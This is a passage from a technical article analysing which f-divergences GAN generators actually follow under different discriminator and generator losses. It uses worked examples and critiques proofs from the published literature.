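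With the same scaling, the log loss has weights γ(π) = 2/(π(1 − π)), which also equal 8 at π = ½ but rise to 22 at π = 0.1 or 0.9 and 202 at π = 0.01 or 0.99. The log loss therefore puts 25 times as much weight as the squared error does on deciding whether a density ratio is above 99 or whether it is below 1/99. This makes it more sensitive to points that almost certainly come from one distribution.

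The losses themselves decompose in the same way. If c is the cost of labelling a generated sample as real and 1 − c the cost of labelling a real one as generated, the best rule labels a sample as real when its class probability exceeds c. A proper loss adds up these costs with weight −L″(c), where L is the lowest expected loss at a point. The weight is 2 for the squared error on probabilities. A real sample with output t is mislabelled in every problem with c > t, so its total cost is

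∫ 2(1 − c) dc = (1 − t)², with c running from t to 1.

For the log loss, the weight is 1/(c(1 − c)), and the same calculation gives −log t.

The weights γ also remove the ambiguity in f, because adding a linear term to f does not change f″. The divergence is symmetric in p and q exactly when γ(π) = γ(1 − π). KL(p ‖ q) is not symmetric, because its weight, 1/(π²(1 − π)), is about 111 at π = 0.1 and about 12 at π = 0.9. Reid and Williamson attribute the difficulty of estimating KL to the rapid growth of this weight near π = 0, where the thresholds are very large. They suggest cutting off the weight near π = 0 and π = 1, which gives a truncated KL divergence.

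Total variation is the opposite extreme, with all its weight at π = ½. An error in the estimated ratio then creates a gap only if it moves the estimate across 1. In the running example, the discriminator estimates ratios of 1.5 and 0.43 where the true ratios are 1.6 and 0.4, so it would have no gap.

### Choosing which ratios to estimate well

Since f″ determines which errors are expensive, we can also start from the errors we most want to avoid and derive a loss. Zellinger does this for applications in which large ratios matter most. None of the log, exponential, KL and least-squares objectives has a weight that increases with the ratio. He proposes the weight f″(u) = e^(2u), which leads to the losses

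−v on a real sample and ½v(log(2v) − 1) on a generated one, with w = ½ log(2v).

Under this weight, the penalty for overestimating the ratio by 0.1 is about 400 million times as large at u = 10 as at u = 0.1. He also considers polynomial weights. The paper writes them as u^(2k), but the formulas that follow correspond to u^k.

He tested the exponential weight on 484 domain adaptation tasks involving text, images and motion-sensor data. In domain adaptation, a model trained on one kind of data has to work on another. The estimated ratios served as importance weights for choosing or combining candidate models. When combining models on Amazon reviews, the exponential weight gave an average accuracy of 78.9%, compared with 78.1% for least squares, 77.4% for the log loss and 76.6% for the exponential loss. The advantage was smaller elsewhere. All four methods were between 51.9% and 52.2% when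 combining models on the image dataset, and within 0.1 percentage points of each other when choosing a single model on the sensor data.

The new weight has drawbacks even where it helps. In a small regression example, it reduced the error on the target data from more than 0.067 with the log loss to less than 0.040, but raised the error on the source data from 0.778 to 0.798. In another example, its ratio estimates were flatter than those of least squares, although the least-squares estimates exploded with only ten samples and little regularisation.

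Zellinger did not test these losses in a GAN, where the case for favouring large ratios is less clear. The ratio is large for data that the generator rarely produces, so estimating it well there could help to detect kinds of samples that the generator misses. But the generator gets its gradient at its own samples, where Uehara and colleagues expect the ratio to be below 1 for most of training. When the ratio is below 1, the log and exponential losses already penalise a given error more heavily than KL or Pearson do.

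## Does the generator follow the divergence that the discriminator measures?

In the zero-sum game, the generator follows the divergence that the discriminator measures, because the gradient it receives from an optimal discriminator equals the gradient of that f-divergence. But many GANs train the generator on a separate loss, the non-saturating loss, while the discriminator keeps the log loss. The discriminator then still measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but the generator follows 2 KL((p + q)/2 ‖ p).

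### Gradient matching in the zero-sum game

Let θ be the generator's weights and q_θ the density of its samples. The generator's update treats the discriminator as a fixed function of x. But the optimal discriminator D* depends on q_θ, so changing θ would also change D*, and backpropagation leaves this effect out.

To see why the omission is harmless, take some weights θ₀ and let D₀ be the optimal discriminator for them. For any other θ, D₀ can do no better than the best discriminator, so

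V(D₀, θ) ≤ max_D V(D, θ),

with equality at θ₀. The gap between the two sides is never negative and is zero at θ₀, so it has a minimum there. If both sides are differentiable, the gradient of the gap is zero at θ₀, and the two sides have the same gradient. The right-hand side is the divergence plus a constant.

A direct calculation gives the same result. Write ∇ for the gradient with respect to θ, and use the f-GAN losses, in which a generated sample costs l0(w) = w f′(w) − f(w). Then

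∇D_f(p, q_θ) = ∇∫ q_θ f(p/q_θ) dx = ∫ [f(u) − u f′(u)] ∇q_θ dx = −∫ l0(u) ∇q_θ dx.

The last expression is the gradient of V when the discriminator stays fixed at w = u, because the average over the data does not depend on θ. Training estimates this gradient by rewriting the average over q_θ as an average over the noise z and differentiating l0(w(G(z))) with respect to θ.

*Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues, 2020) calls this property gradient matching. Goodfellow and colleagues had already described it for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and Shannon and colleagues believe they were the first to state it for f-GANs in general. Gradient matching means that a better discriminator always gives a better estimate of the divergence's gradient, so if the zero-sum generator gets a weak gradient from a strong discriminator, the divergence itself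 is nearly flat.

In the running example, let a be the generator's share of A, so that q = (a, 1 − a). At a = 0.5, the derivative of V with the discriminator fixed is

log(1 − D*(A)) − log(1 − D*(B)) = log 0.385 − log 0.714 = −0.619,

which is also the derivative of 2 JS(p, q). Gradient descent therefore raises the share of A, as it should.

The match holds only at the point where the discriminator is optimal. With the discriminator fixed, V is a straight line in a that touches the curve max_D V from below at that point. If a rises to 0.6, the old discriminator gives V = −1.347, while a re-optimised one gives −1.338. The line keeps falling past the correct share of 0.8 until a = 1, so a generator trained for too long against one discriminator would end up producing only A.

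*MonoFlow* (Yi, Zhu and Liu, 2023) objects to describing GAN training as divergence minimisation. Two of its arguments are that the discriminator takes only x as input and cannot reflect changes in the generator, and that the zero-sum generator minimises only the second half of V, since the first half, E_p[log D], does not contain the generator. At the optimal discriminator, the second half equals KL(q ‖ m) − log 2, with m = (p + q)/2.

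Both observations are correct, but they do not change the gradient. In the running example, the derivative of KL(q ‖ m) is −0.289, but the generator follows −0.619, the derivative of 2 JS. This is because a small change δ(x) in D* changes the first half of V by ∫ (p + q) δ dx and the second half by −∫ (p + q) δ dx. Backpropagation leaves out the second change, which the first would have cancelled.

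### The non-saturating loss

The zero-sum generator minimises E_q[log(1 − D)]. Early in training, the discriminator confidently recognises most generated samples, so D is close to 0 on them. The derivative of log(1 − D) with respect to the raw score v is −D, so it is also close to 0. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested that the generator minimise E_q[−log D] instead. The derivative of −log D is −(1 − D), which at D = 0.01 is 99 times as large as the derivative of the original loss.

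If the generator minimises something other than V, the discriminator's loss and optimum stay the same, but the generator's gradient need not match that of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The proof that the two gradients match assumes that both networks use V.

### A test for any generator loss

Suppose that, at the optimal discriminator, the generator pays g(r) for a sample at x, where r = q(x)/p(x). With the discriminator fixed, the gradient of the average loss is ∫ g(r) ∇q_θ dx. Now choose a function h with h′ = g and h(1) = 0. By the chain rule,

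∇∫ p h(q_θ/p) dx = ∫ p h′(q_θ/p) (∇q_θ/p) dx = ∫ g(r) ∇q_θ dx.

The generator's update therefore follows the integral of p h(q/p), which equals E_q[f(u)] with u = p/q and f(u) = u h(1/u). Since f″(u) = h″(1/u)/u³, f is convex exactly when h is, and h is convex exactly when its derivative g is non-decreasing. So the generator follows an f-divergence if and only if its loss is a non-decreasing function of r. Adding a constant to g doesn't change the update, because q_θ always integrates to 1.

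The condition also has a meaning for individual samples. Gradient descent moves a sample at x in the direction

−∇_x g(r) = r g′(r) ∇_x log u,

where ∇_x is the gradient with respect to the sample. If g is increasing, every sample moves in the direction in which the density ratio u = p/q rises fastest. Different losses only change the speed, r g′(r), which is the same number as u² f″(u). If g decreases somewhere, samples there move towards lower density ratios, where the generator already puts too much mass relative to the data.

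The table shows the test's results for four losses. Its fourth column gives the speed for a sample to which the discriminator assigns a 1% probability of being real.

| Generator's loss on a sample | g(r) | Speed | Speed at D* = 0.01 | Divergence followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log(1 − D), zero-sum | log(r/(1 + r)) | D* | 0.01 | 2 JS(p, q) |
| −log D, non-saturating | log(1 + r) | 1 − D* | 0.99 | 2 KL(m ‖ p) |
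| log(1 − D) − log D | log r | 1 | 1 | KL(q ‖ p) |
| −w, zero-sum game for KL(p ‖ q) | −1/r | u | 0.0101 | KL(p ‖ q) |

The loss in the third row is the sum of the losses in the first two, and it equals −v, where v is the discriminator's raw score. Huszár proposed it as an alternative update for GANs. In the supplement to *f-GAN*, Nowozin and colleagues say it corresponds to reverse KL when the discriminator is close to optimal.

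Yi and colleagues prove a version of the test in which the generator's reward is any strictly increasing function of log u. They show that every such function belongs to some strictly convex f, and that if samples could move freely, each of these losses would keep lowering KL(q ‖ p) until q equalled p. This helps explain why very different generator losses can work. Besides the usual losses, they trained generators on −v and on −arcsinh(v), and both produced recognisable faces.

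Yi and colleagues conclude from this that GANs are better understood as moving samples along a flow than as minimising a divergence. By their own result, the two descriptions are equivalent when the discriminator is optimal, because each flow follows the gradient of an f-divergence. Unlike a flow, however, a generator cannot move its samples independently, because they all depend on the same weights. The samples' relative speeds under the flow therefore determine which errors the generator corrects when it cannot correct them all.

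The same calculation appears in recent work on diffusion models. *One-step Diffusion Models with f-Divergence Distribution Matching* (2025) trains a one-step generator to imitate a slower, multi-step teacher. The generator's samples follow the difference between the gradients of the teacher's and the generator's log densities, multiplied by u² f″(u). For reverse KL this factor is 1, so the update does not require the density ratio u. *Intrinsic Distribution Matching* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses this reverse KL update to train text-to-image generators with up to 20 billion parameters.

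### The softened reverse KL divergence

For the non-saturating loss, −log D* = −log(u/(1 + u)) = log(1 + r). This increases with r, so it passes the test. Integrating it gives

h(r) = (1 + r) log(1 + r) − r + 1 − 2 log 2,

where the constant makes h(1) = 0. The generator therefore follows

∫ p h(q/p) dx = ∫ (p + q) log((p + q)/(2p)) dx = 2 KL(m ‖ p).

Shannon and colleagues named KL(m ‖ p) the softened reverse KL, because it replaces q in KL(q ‖ p) with the mixture m. Shannon's usual scaling multiplies it by 4. For the running example, m = (0.65, 0.35) and

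2 KL(m ‖ p) = 2 × [0.65 log(0.65/0.8) + 0.35 log(0.35/0.2)] = 0.122.

The derivative with respect to the share of A is −0.767, compared with −0.619 for 2 JS. Both have the right sign. As with other smooth f-divergences, the choice of divergence matters mostly when the distributions are far apart or when the generator cannot reproduce the data exactly.

*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* had found the same objective three years earlier, but wrote it as KL(q ‖ p) − 2 JS(p, q). The paper says that the minus sign pushes the distributions apart, "which seems like a fault in the update".

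The two expressions are equal, as Shannon and colleagues point out. Writing out the logarithms gives

KL(q ‖ p) − KL(p ‖ m) − KL(q ‖ m) = ∫ q log(m/p) dx + ∫ p log(m/p) dx = 2 KL(m ‖ p),

or 0.223 − 0.101 = 0.122 in the running example. So the difference is never negative, and there is no fault in the update. The speeds in the earlier table show why. The reverse KL term moves each sample with speed 1 towards higher density ratios, and the Jensen–Shannon term subtracts D*, which is at most 1. The negative term can slow a sample down but never turn it around.

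Lui, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Manifold Learning on Generative Adversarial Networks*, derived the gradient as the average over q of (1 + log(m/p)) ∇log q_θ. They argued that the non-saturating loss is worse at finding parts of the data that the generator misses, because the factor 1 + log(m/p) is smaller where p is larger. But only differences in this factor between points affect the gradient. The average of ∇log q_θ over q is zero, so replacing the 1 with any other constant leaves the gradient unchanged. In the running example, the factor is 0.792 at A and 1.560 at B, and the difference, −0.767, correctly moves mass from B to A.

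### The value of a loss and the gradient it gives

At the optimal discriminator, the non-saturating loss has the value E_q[log(1 + q/p)], but the generator does not follow the gradient of this formula. The formula contains q twice, once in the average and once inside the logarithm, and backpropagation accounts only for the first. In the zero-sum game, this omission does not change the gradient, because the average over the data contributes a term that cancels the omitted one. The non-saturating loss has no average over the data, so its value and its gradient correspond to different divergences.

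The next table shows the difference for the running example at a = 0.5.

| Quantity | Value | Derivative with respect to a |
|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating loss, discriminator fixed at D* | 0.869 | −0.767 |
| 2 KL(m ‖ p) | 0.122 | −0.767 |
| Non-saturating loss minus log 2, discriminator optimal at every a | 0.176 | −1.097 |
| 2 JS(p, q) | 0.101 | −0.619 |
| KL(q ‖ p) | 0.223 | −1.386 |

In *Improved generator objectives for GANs*, Poole, Alemi and colleagues (2016) recognised that the two networks can have different divergences, and that the generator of an ordinary GAN does not minimise Jensen–Shannon. They derived f(u) = log(1 + 1/u) by matching the value of the generator's loss. Subtracting log 2 gives the divergence in the third row, which equals 2 KL(m ‖ p) + KL(p ‖ m). This divergence resembles the softened reverse KL but has a different gradient, so non-saturating training does not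 minimise it. Poole is also an author of the 2020 paper that makes this correction.

Poole and colleagues used the same idea to target any f-divergence. They train the generator to minimise E_q[f(w)], where w is the density ratio implied by the discriminator. This objective equals the f-divergence when the discriminator is optimal, but its gradient with the discriminator held fixed can be badly wrong.

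For KL(p ‖ q), the recipe's loss on a generated sample is w log w. In the running example, the derivative of this loss with respect to a is 0.752 − (−0.367) = 1.119, while the derivative of KL(p ‖ q) is −1.2. Gradient descent on the loss would therefore lower the share of A, moving the generator away from the data. The loss fails the test because g(r) = −(log r)/r decreases until r reaches e, about 2.72. The recipe works for reverse KL because −log w becomes log r, which always increases.

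They also tried the recipe on CIFAR-10, training every discriminator with the log loss and having the generators target a range of divergences. By eye, they judged that two of the objectives gave samples with too much green and brown and too little variety. The objectives meant for squared Hellinger and KL(p ‖ q) gave more varied samples that looked no worse. This shows that the generator's loss can affect the samples, but not that each generator minimised its intended divergence. The KL objective probably worked at all because, when the score v is below −1 (D below 0.27), w log w falls as v rises. Training therefore still raises the scores of samples that the discriminator confidently rejects.

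The distinction also matters for monitoring. Shannon and colleagues advise against using the non-saturating loss to judge progress, because it covers only one of the two averages in the bound for the softened reverse KL. Shannon gives the full bound, which in the scaling used here is

2 KL(m ‖ p) ≥ 1 − 2 log 2 − E_p[e^(−v) + log D] − E_q[log D].

With the optimal discriminator, the right-hand side is 0.122 in the running example. The term e^(−v) may be a drawback because it becomes very large if the discriminator confidently rejects even a few real samples.

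### Does the change preserve the stationary point?

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the non-saturating loss has the same fixed point as the original game. This is true if the generator can reach q = p. Otherwise, the minimum depends on the divergence.

Nowozin and colleagues extended both the method and the claim to f-GANs. Their generator maximises E_q[T] instead of minimising −E_q[f*(T)]. The two gradients differ only by the factor f*′(T), the derivative of the convex conjugate. At the optimal discriminator this factor equals p/q, which they argue is one at the stationary point. The proof in their supplement makes the same assumption.

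The argument has two problems. First, the factor is a separate weight for each sample (1.6 at A and 0.4 at B in the running example), so it does not rescale the whole gradient by a single number. Second, it equals one everywhere only if q = p, so the proof assumes that the generator has already matched the data. At a stationary point where q differs from p, the weighted contributions of the samples cancel, but the unweighted ones generally do not.

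Training with KL(p ‖ q) gives the clearest counterexample. The optimal discriminator outputs T* = log u + 1. In the zero-sum game, the generator's loss on a sample is −f*(T*) = −u = −1/r. Integrating −1/r gives h(r) = −log r, and

∫ p h(q/p) dx = ∫ p log(p/q) dx = KL(p ‖ q).

After the change, the loss is −T* = log r − 1. Integrating it with respect to r gives r log r plus a linear term, and the corresponding divergence is ∫ q log(q/p) dx = KL(q ‖ p). The supposedly harmless change therefore reverses the direction of the KL divergence.

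The non-saturating generator minimises l1, the loss that the discriminator uses for real samples. For an f-GAN this loss is −f′(u), so g(r) = −f′(1/r). Because f is convex, g never decreases, so the modified update always follows some f-divergence. Shannon and colleagues show that the function defining this divergence has second derivative f″(u)/u. The table gives the results for five divergences, with values for the running example.

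| Divergence measured by the discriminator | Value | Divergence followed by the non-saturating generator | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson chi-squared | 0.360 | 2 KL(p ‖ q) | 0.385 |
| KL(p ‖ q) | 0.193 | KL(q ‖ p) | 0.223 |
| KL(q ‖ p) | 0.223 | ½ ∫ (p − q)²/p | 0.281 |
| 2 JS(p, q) | 0.101 | 2 KL(m ‖ p) | 0.122 |
| Total variation | 0.300 | Total variation | 0.300 |

Dividing f″ by u gives more weight to points where the generator has too much mass (u < 1) and less to points where it has too little. Total variation is the exception because its f has all its curvature at u = 1, where dividing by u has no effect.

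Nowozin and colleagues' own experiment shows how far apart the stationary points can be. They fitted a single Gaussian to a mixture of two Gaussians by minimising each divergence numerically, without a discriminator. The best fit under KL(p ‖ q) had a mean of 1.01 and a standard deviation of 1.83. Under KL(q ‖ p), the mean was 1.58 and the standard deviation 1.63. With an optimal discriminator, switching the KL generator to the non-saturating update would move its target from the first fit to the second.

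### Fitting one Gaussian to a mixture of two

Shannon and colleagues then tested their conclusions on a similar problem using GAN training. The data came in equal parts from a narrow Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, and a wider one, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The generator was a single Gaussian, so it could not match the data, and different divergences had different minima. Because the generator had only two parameters, its mean and standard deviation, they could plot the whole course of training on a contour map of each divergence. Both parameters started at 1.8.

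The discriminator was a small network with two hidden layers of 20 units. It always trained on the log loss and took five steps for every generator step, with batches of 256 samples. Only the generator's loss varied between the four versions:

- the zero-sum loss, for Jensen–Shannon;
- the non-saturating loss, for the softened reverse KL;
- a loss whose gradient matches reverse KL;
- a loss whose gradient matches the divergence of Poole and colleagues.

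Each run lasted 4,000 generator updates of plain stochastic gradient descent. Each version had two runs with the learned discriminator and two with the exact optimal discriminator, which could be calculated because both densities were known.

In all four versions, training ended close to the minimum of the divergence that the theory predicted. For example, the zero-sum generator approached the minimum of Jensen–Shannon, and the non-saturating generator approached that of the softened reverse KL. Shannon and colleagues show these end points on the contour maps but do not list their coordinates. Since every version trained the discriminator on the same loss, the end points differed only because of the generator's loss. This difference contradicts the claim that the non-saturating loss leaves the stationary point unchanged.

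The learned discriminator was never optimal, so the generator did not exactly follow the gradient of the divergence. It still ended near the right minimum, but this was an easy case, with one-dimensional data, a generator with two parameters and fresh samples at every step. Shannon and colleagues therefore describe f-GAN training as approximate divergence minimisation. Fedus and colleagues had argued against the divergence view partly because the non-saturating loss gives a large gradient where the Jensen–Shannon divergence is almost flat. Shannon and colleagues use their result to reply that this gradient comes from the softened reverse KL, which is not flat there.

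## What happens when the two networks use different losses?

The two networks can have different losses because the generator needs only the density ratio r = q/p from the discriminator, and many discriminator losses yield it. With an optimal discriminator, the generator follows the gradient of an f-divergence if its own loss on a sample never decreases as r grows. Most published designs meet this condition, but the least-squares GAN with labels −1 and 1 and a generator target of 0 does not, even though its designers gave a proof that it minimises a Pearson chi-squared divergence.

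### Hybrid training

Shannon and colleagues call training hybrid if the discriminator uses the objective for one f-divergence and the generator follows another. The discriminator supplies an estimate w of the density ratio. To follow D_f, the generator minimises

E_q[f(w) − w f′(w)].

This is the negative of the f-GAN loss on generated samples, so its gradient equals that of D_f when w = u. The usual non-saturating GAN is a hybrid that trains the discriminator with the log loss and the generator with the softened reverse KL.

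The table gives the generator's loss, up to an additive constant, for five target divergences when the discriminator uses the log loss, so that w = e^v and D is the sigmoid of v. The last column gives the derivative with respect to the generator's share of A in the running example, which equals the derivative of the target divergence in every row.

| Target divergence | Generator's loss on a sample | Loss at A, B | Derivative |
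|---|---|---|---|
| KL(p ‖ q) | −e^v | −1.600, −0.400 | −1.200 |
| KL(q ‖ p) | −v | −0.470, 0.916 | −1.386 |
| Squared Hellinger | −e^(v/2) | −1.265, −0.632 | −0.632 |
| Pearson chi-squared | −e^(2v) | −2.560, −0.160 | −2.400 |
| Triangular discrimination | −4D² | −1.515, −0.327 | −1.188 |

The recipe of Poole and colleagues minimises E_q[f(w)] instead. Yi and colleagues tested it by fitting one two-dimensional Gaussian to another with an ordinary GAN discriminator. Reverse KL worked, but KL(p ‖ q), chi-squared, Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon all failed. The loss −w^1.5 also worked, although −u^1.5 is concave and so defines no divergence. The gradient test explains this success, because at the optimum −w^1.5 equals −r^(−1.5), which increases with r.

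Yi and colleagues also fixed the original zero-sum GAN on MNIST by adding a constant C to the score in the generator's loss, changing it to log(1 − sigmoid(v + C)). With C = 3 or 5, the generator produced plausible digits. By the formula above, this hybrid follows the weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence with π/(1 − π) = e^C. The two values of C give π = 0.953 and 0.993, close to the reverse KL end of that family. For a sample with D = 0.01, they raise the speed from 0.01 to 0.17 and 0.60, respectively.

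A single discriminator can also be used to monitor several divergences at once, as Shannon and colleagues suggest. The imperfect discriminator from the running example, with outputs 0.6 and 0.3, gives a lower bound of 0.191 for KL(p ‖ q), whose true value is 0.193, and a lower bound of 0.221 for KL(q ‖ p), whose true value is 0.223. Some pairings of losses are risky, however. For example, a Pearson generator's loss squares the estimated ratio, but a log-loss discriminator puts little weight on errors in large ratios.

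### The Pearson claim for least-squares GANs

Mao, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks*, replaced the log loss with a squared error. Their discriminator aims to output a label b on real samples and a on generated ones. The generator minimises ½E_q[(D − c)²], where c is the output that it wants the discriminator to give. The optimal discriminator is

D* = (bp + aq)/(p + q).

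To derive a divergence, they add ½E_p[(D − c)²] to the generator's loss, arguing that this term does not contain the generator's parameters. After substituting D*, twice the loss is

∫ [(b − c)p + (a − c)q]²/(p + q) dx.

If b − c = 1 and b − a = 2, the numerator becomes (p − q)². Mao and colleagues call the result the Pearson chi-squared divergence between p + q and 2q.

The algebra is correct, but ∫ (p − q)²/(p + q) is the triangular discrimination, which the squared-error discriminator already measures. Le and colleagues identified it by that name. It equals twice the Pearson divergence between q and the mixture m, with m in the denominator, and differs from the Pearson divergence between p and q. In the running example, the triangular discrimination is 0.198 and the Pearson divergence between p and q is 0.360.

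*Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) repeats the claim with p + q and 2q, but other papers leave them out. The survey *How Generative Adversarial Networks and Their Variants Work* (Hong, Hwang and colleagues, 2017) lists the least-squares GAN under Pearson chi-squared with the function (t − 1)². *Regularizing Generative Adversarial Networks under Limited Data* (2021) describes triangular discrimination as a symmetric, smoothed version of the chi-squared divergence in the least-squares GAN, although the two are the same quantity.

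### The target label decides whether the update follows a divergence

The added term is a more serious problem than the name. While D is fixed, the term does not affect the generator's gradient. When the proof replaces D with D*, the term depends on q and changes the resulting divergence. The proof therefore gives the value of a modified loss, whose gradient may differ from the one used to update the generator.

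We can apply the gradient test directly. With labels −1 and 1 and target 0, D* = (1 − r)/(1 + r), so

g(r) = ½[(1 − r)/(1 + r)]² and g′(r) = −2(1 − r)/(1 + r)³.

This is negative for r < 1, so the update does not follow the gradient of any f-divergence. The update pushes samples towards lower density ratios where the generator puts too little mass.

With labels 0 and 1 and target 1, g(r) = ½[r/(1 + r)]², which always increases. The generator now minimises the discriminator's loss for real samples, so this is the non-saturating version of the squared-error game. Integrating g gives the divergence that it follows,

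KL(p ‖ m) − Δ/8,

where Δ is the triangular discrimination. Its value in the running example is 0.029.

For general labels with b > a, the derivative g′ has the same sign as c − D*. Since D* can lie anywhere between a and b, the update follows an f-divergence only if c is at least b. The Pearson proof requires b − c = 1 and b − a = 2, which puts c halfway between a and b, so the update does not follow an f-divergence in any scheme the proof covers.

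The next table varies the generator's share of A in the running example, where the correct share is 80%. A negative derivative means gradient descent raises the share.

| Generator's share of A | Update with labels −1, 1 and target 0 | Update with labels 0, 1 and target 1 | Derivative of ½Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.100 | −0.329 | −1.514 |
| 20% | 0 | −0.300 | −1.200 |
| 50% | −0.065 | −0.181 | −0.594 |
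| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | −0.054 | 0.085 | 0.446 |

With target 0, the generator approaches the correct share of A, 80%, only when its own share is between 20% and 80%. A generator that starts at 20% does not move, and one that starts at 10% moves away from the data. If a step overshoots 80%, to 90% for example, the generator produces too much A and the next update makes it produce more.

These results assume an optimal discriminator, and the scheme works much better in practice than they suggest. Mao and colleagues (2016) found that the two label schemes performed similarly, and trained their models with target 1, which the Pearson proof does not cover. In a 2017 follow-up, *On the Effectiveness of Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks*, Mao, Li and colleagues got better image-quality scores with target 0 on all four datasets.

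A likely reason is that the two updates conflict only for samples that the discriminator scores as more likely real than generated, and there are few of these early in training. Mao and colleagues describe the purpose of the loss as moving samples towards the decision boundary, which matches the calculation for target 0.

"Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks" also argues that the squared error reduces vanishing gradients because it is flat at only one point. That is true of the loss as a function of D, but the optimal discriminator D* is nearly flat as a function of the sample where its output is close to 0 or 1. With target 1, a sample moves at speed D*(1 − D*)², which is 0.0098 at D* = 0.01, compared with 0.01 for the original zero-sum loss. Any improvement in the gradients must therefore come from discriminators that are not optimal.

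### Hinge GANs have the right gradient in the wrong place

In a hinge GAN, the discriminator uses the hinge loss and the generator usually minimises −E_q[v]. The zero-sum loss, −E_q[max(0, 1 + v)], would give the generator no gradient from samples that score below −1.

The optimal score is 1 where u > 1 and −1 where u < 1, so g(r) is −1 for r < 1 and 1 for r > 1. This function never decreases, and integrating it gives ∣r − 1∣. The corresponding divergence is ∫ ∣p − q∣, which is twice the total variation. In the running example the derivative is −2, as expected.

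With continuous data, however, backpropagation cannot compute this gradient. The optimal score is constant on each side of the boundary u = 1, so its slope at a generated sample is zero almost everywhere. The whole gradient comes from the jump at the boundary, where a random sample lands with probability zero.

For example, suppose the data are normal with mean 0 and the generated samples are normal with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1, so the boundary is at 1. The derivative of twice the total variation with respect to the generator's mean is 0.484, but the gradient at every sample is zero.

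A real discriminator is a continuous function, so its score needs some distance to change from 1 to −1. Suppose it falls in a straight line with slope −k around the boundary:

| Steepness k | Average gradient | Share of generated samples with a nonzero gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.477 | 47.7% |
| 10 | 0.484 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 0.484 | 0.5% |

The average gradient is nearly the same in every row, but a steep discriminator concentrates it on very few samples. At k = 100, most batches of 64 would contain no useful sample. So hinge GANs can work because the discriminator stays far enough from its optimum to keep a gentle slope. Limiting its training or how quickly its output can change helps keep the slope gentle. While all scores lie between −1 and 1, the discriminator's objective also matches the Wasserstein GAN's, apart from a constant.

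### Two α-losses

Welfert and colleagues give the discriminator an α-loss with parameter α_D and the generator one with parameter α_G. The generator's objective is

V_G = −E_p[ℓ_αG(D)] − E_q[ℓ_αG(1 − D)].

They prove that, under suitable conditions on the two parameters, V_G at the optimal discriminator equals an f-divergence up to a constant.

Substituting D* = p^α_D/(p^α_D + q^α_D) gives a function of u that is convex only for some values of α_D and α_G. Its second derivative at u = 1 has the same sign as 2α_G − α_D, so α_G must be at least α_D/2. Convexity near u = 0 also requires α_G ≤ α_D when α_D > 1, and α_G ≥ α_D/(α_D + 1) when α_D ≤ 1.

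These conditions concern the value of V_G, but the generator's update uses only the second average in V_G, for which g(r) = −ℓ_αG(1 − D*). This function increases with r for every finite, positive α_D and every positive α_G, so the update follows an f-divergence even when the value of V_G does not define one. The same is true of the non-saturating version, in which the generator minimises E_q[ℓ_αG(D)].

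The values α_D = 3 and α_G = 1 violate the first condition. In the running example, V_G is −1.386 when the generator matches the data and −1.423 when the generator's share of A is 70%, so matching the data does not minimise V_G. However, the derivative used in the update at 70% is −0.654, so the update correctly raises the share.

Even when the conditions hold, the value and the update can correspond to different divergences. For α_D = ½ and α_G = 1, the update at a 50% share has derivative −0.327, while the derivative of V_G with a re-optimised discriminator is −0.473. They always agree when α_D = α_G, because the game is then zero-sum.

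### A general theorem about the generator's value

Veiner, Alajaji and Gharesifard (2024), in *A Unifying Generator Loss Function for Generative Adversarial Networks*, allow a broader class of generator losses. Let L(t) be the penalty when the discriminator gives probability t to the correct label. Their Theorem 1 requires that

- the discriminator's optimum is p/(p + q);
- the generator's loss treats the two labels symmetrically;
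- tL(t/2) is continuous and either convex or concave for t between 0 and 2, and strictly so around t = 1.

The generator's objective, −E_p[L(D)] − E_q[L(1 − D)], then has the value

2a JD_f(p, q) − 2ab

at the optimal discriminator. Here JD_f is the average of D_f(p, m) and D_f(q, m), and f(t) = −t(L(t/2)/a − b). The constants a and b make f convex with f(1) = 0. For the log loss, f(t) = t log t and JD_f is the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

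The theorem's claim that the value is lowest when p = q holds only in the concave case, where a is positive. In the convex case a is negative, so a larger divergence gives a lower value. With L(t) = t², for instance, the objective is −0.5 when p = q and −0.648 in the running example at a 50% share.

The theorem is again about values. With the discriminator fixed, g(r) = −L(r/(1 + r)), so the update follows an f-divergence if and only if the penalty L(t) never increases with t, the probability the discriminator gives to the correct label. Every α-loss has this property. Those with α < ½ belong to the convex case, and their value is highest at p = q, but the update still follows an f-divergence.

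### Losses that are divergences but do not follow one

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *GANs beyond divergence minimization*, argued that most generators do not minimise a divergence. Their losses push the discriminator's output on generated samples towards the label for real data. But when p = q, an optimal discriminator outputs the midpoint between the labels (½ for labels 0 and 1). Jolicoeur-Martineau therefore proposed losses that compare the output with this midpoint, and proved that, for an optimal discriminator, they are zero only when p = q.

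This proof is also about values. If the loss on each generated sample is the distance between D and ½, the loss falls as r rises to 1 and grows as r increases further, so it fails the gradient test. If the distance is squared, the loss is the same as the target-0 least-squares loss apart from a factor of 2.

Comparing the discriminator's average output with the midpoint avoids the problem. The average of D* over generated samples is below ½ unless p = q, so the gradient is a positive multiple of the gradient of −E_q[D]. Since −D* = −1/(1 + r) increases with r, the update moves in the direction that lowers KL(p ‖ m).

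Jolicoeur-Martineau tested these losses on points from a two-dimensional spiral. The error measures how far real and generated points are from their nearest neighbours in the other set. The table gives the range of median errors over several distance functions.

| What the generator matches | Passes the gradient test | Error, log-loss discriminator | Error, squared-error discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
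| Each output to the midpoint | No | 0.282–1.693 | 0.147–0.164 |
| Each output to the real label | Yes | 0.050–0.058 | 0.052–0.053 |
| Average output to the midpoint | Yes | 0.052–0.062 | 0.053–0.057 |

Jolicoeur-Martineau expected the first row to do best, and took its failure as evidence that generators do not improve by minimising a divergence. But the losses in the first row fail the gradient test because they have the value of a divergence without its gradient, which could explain the result instead. On CIFAR-10, all three kinds performed about equally well in single, short runs. An optimal discriminator is much harder to learn for images than for points in a plane, so the test is probably less informative about those runs.

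### Comparing pairs of samples

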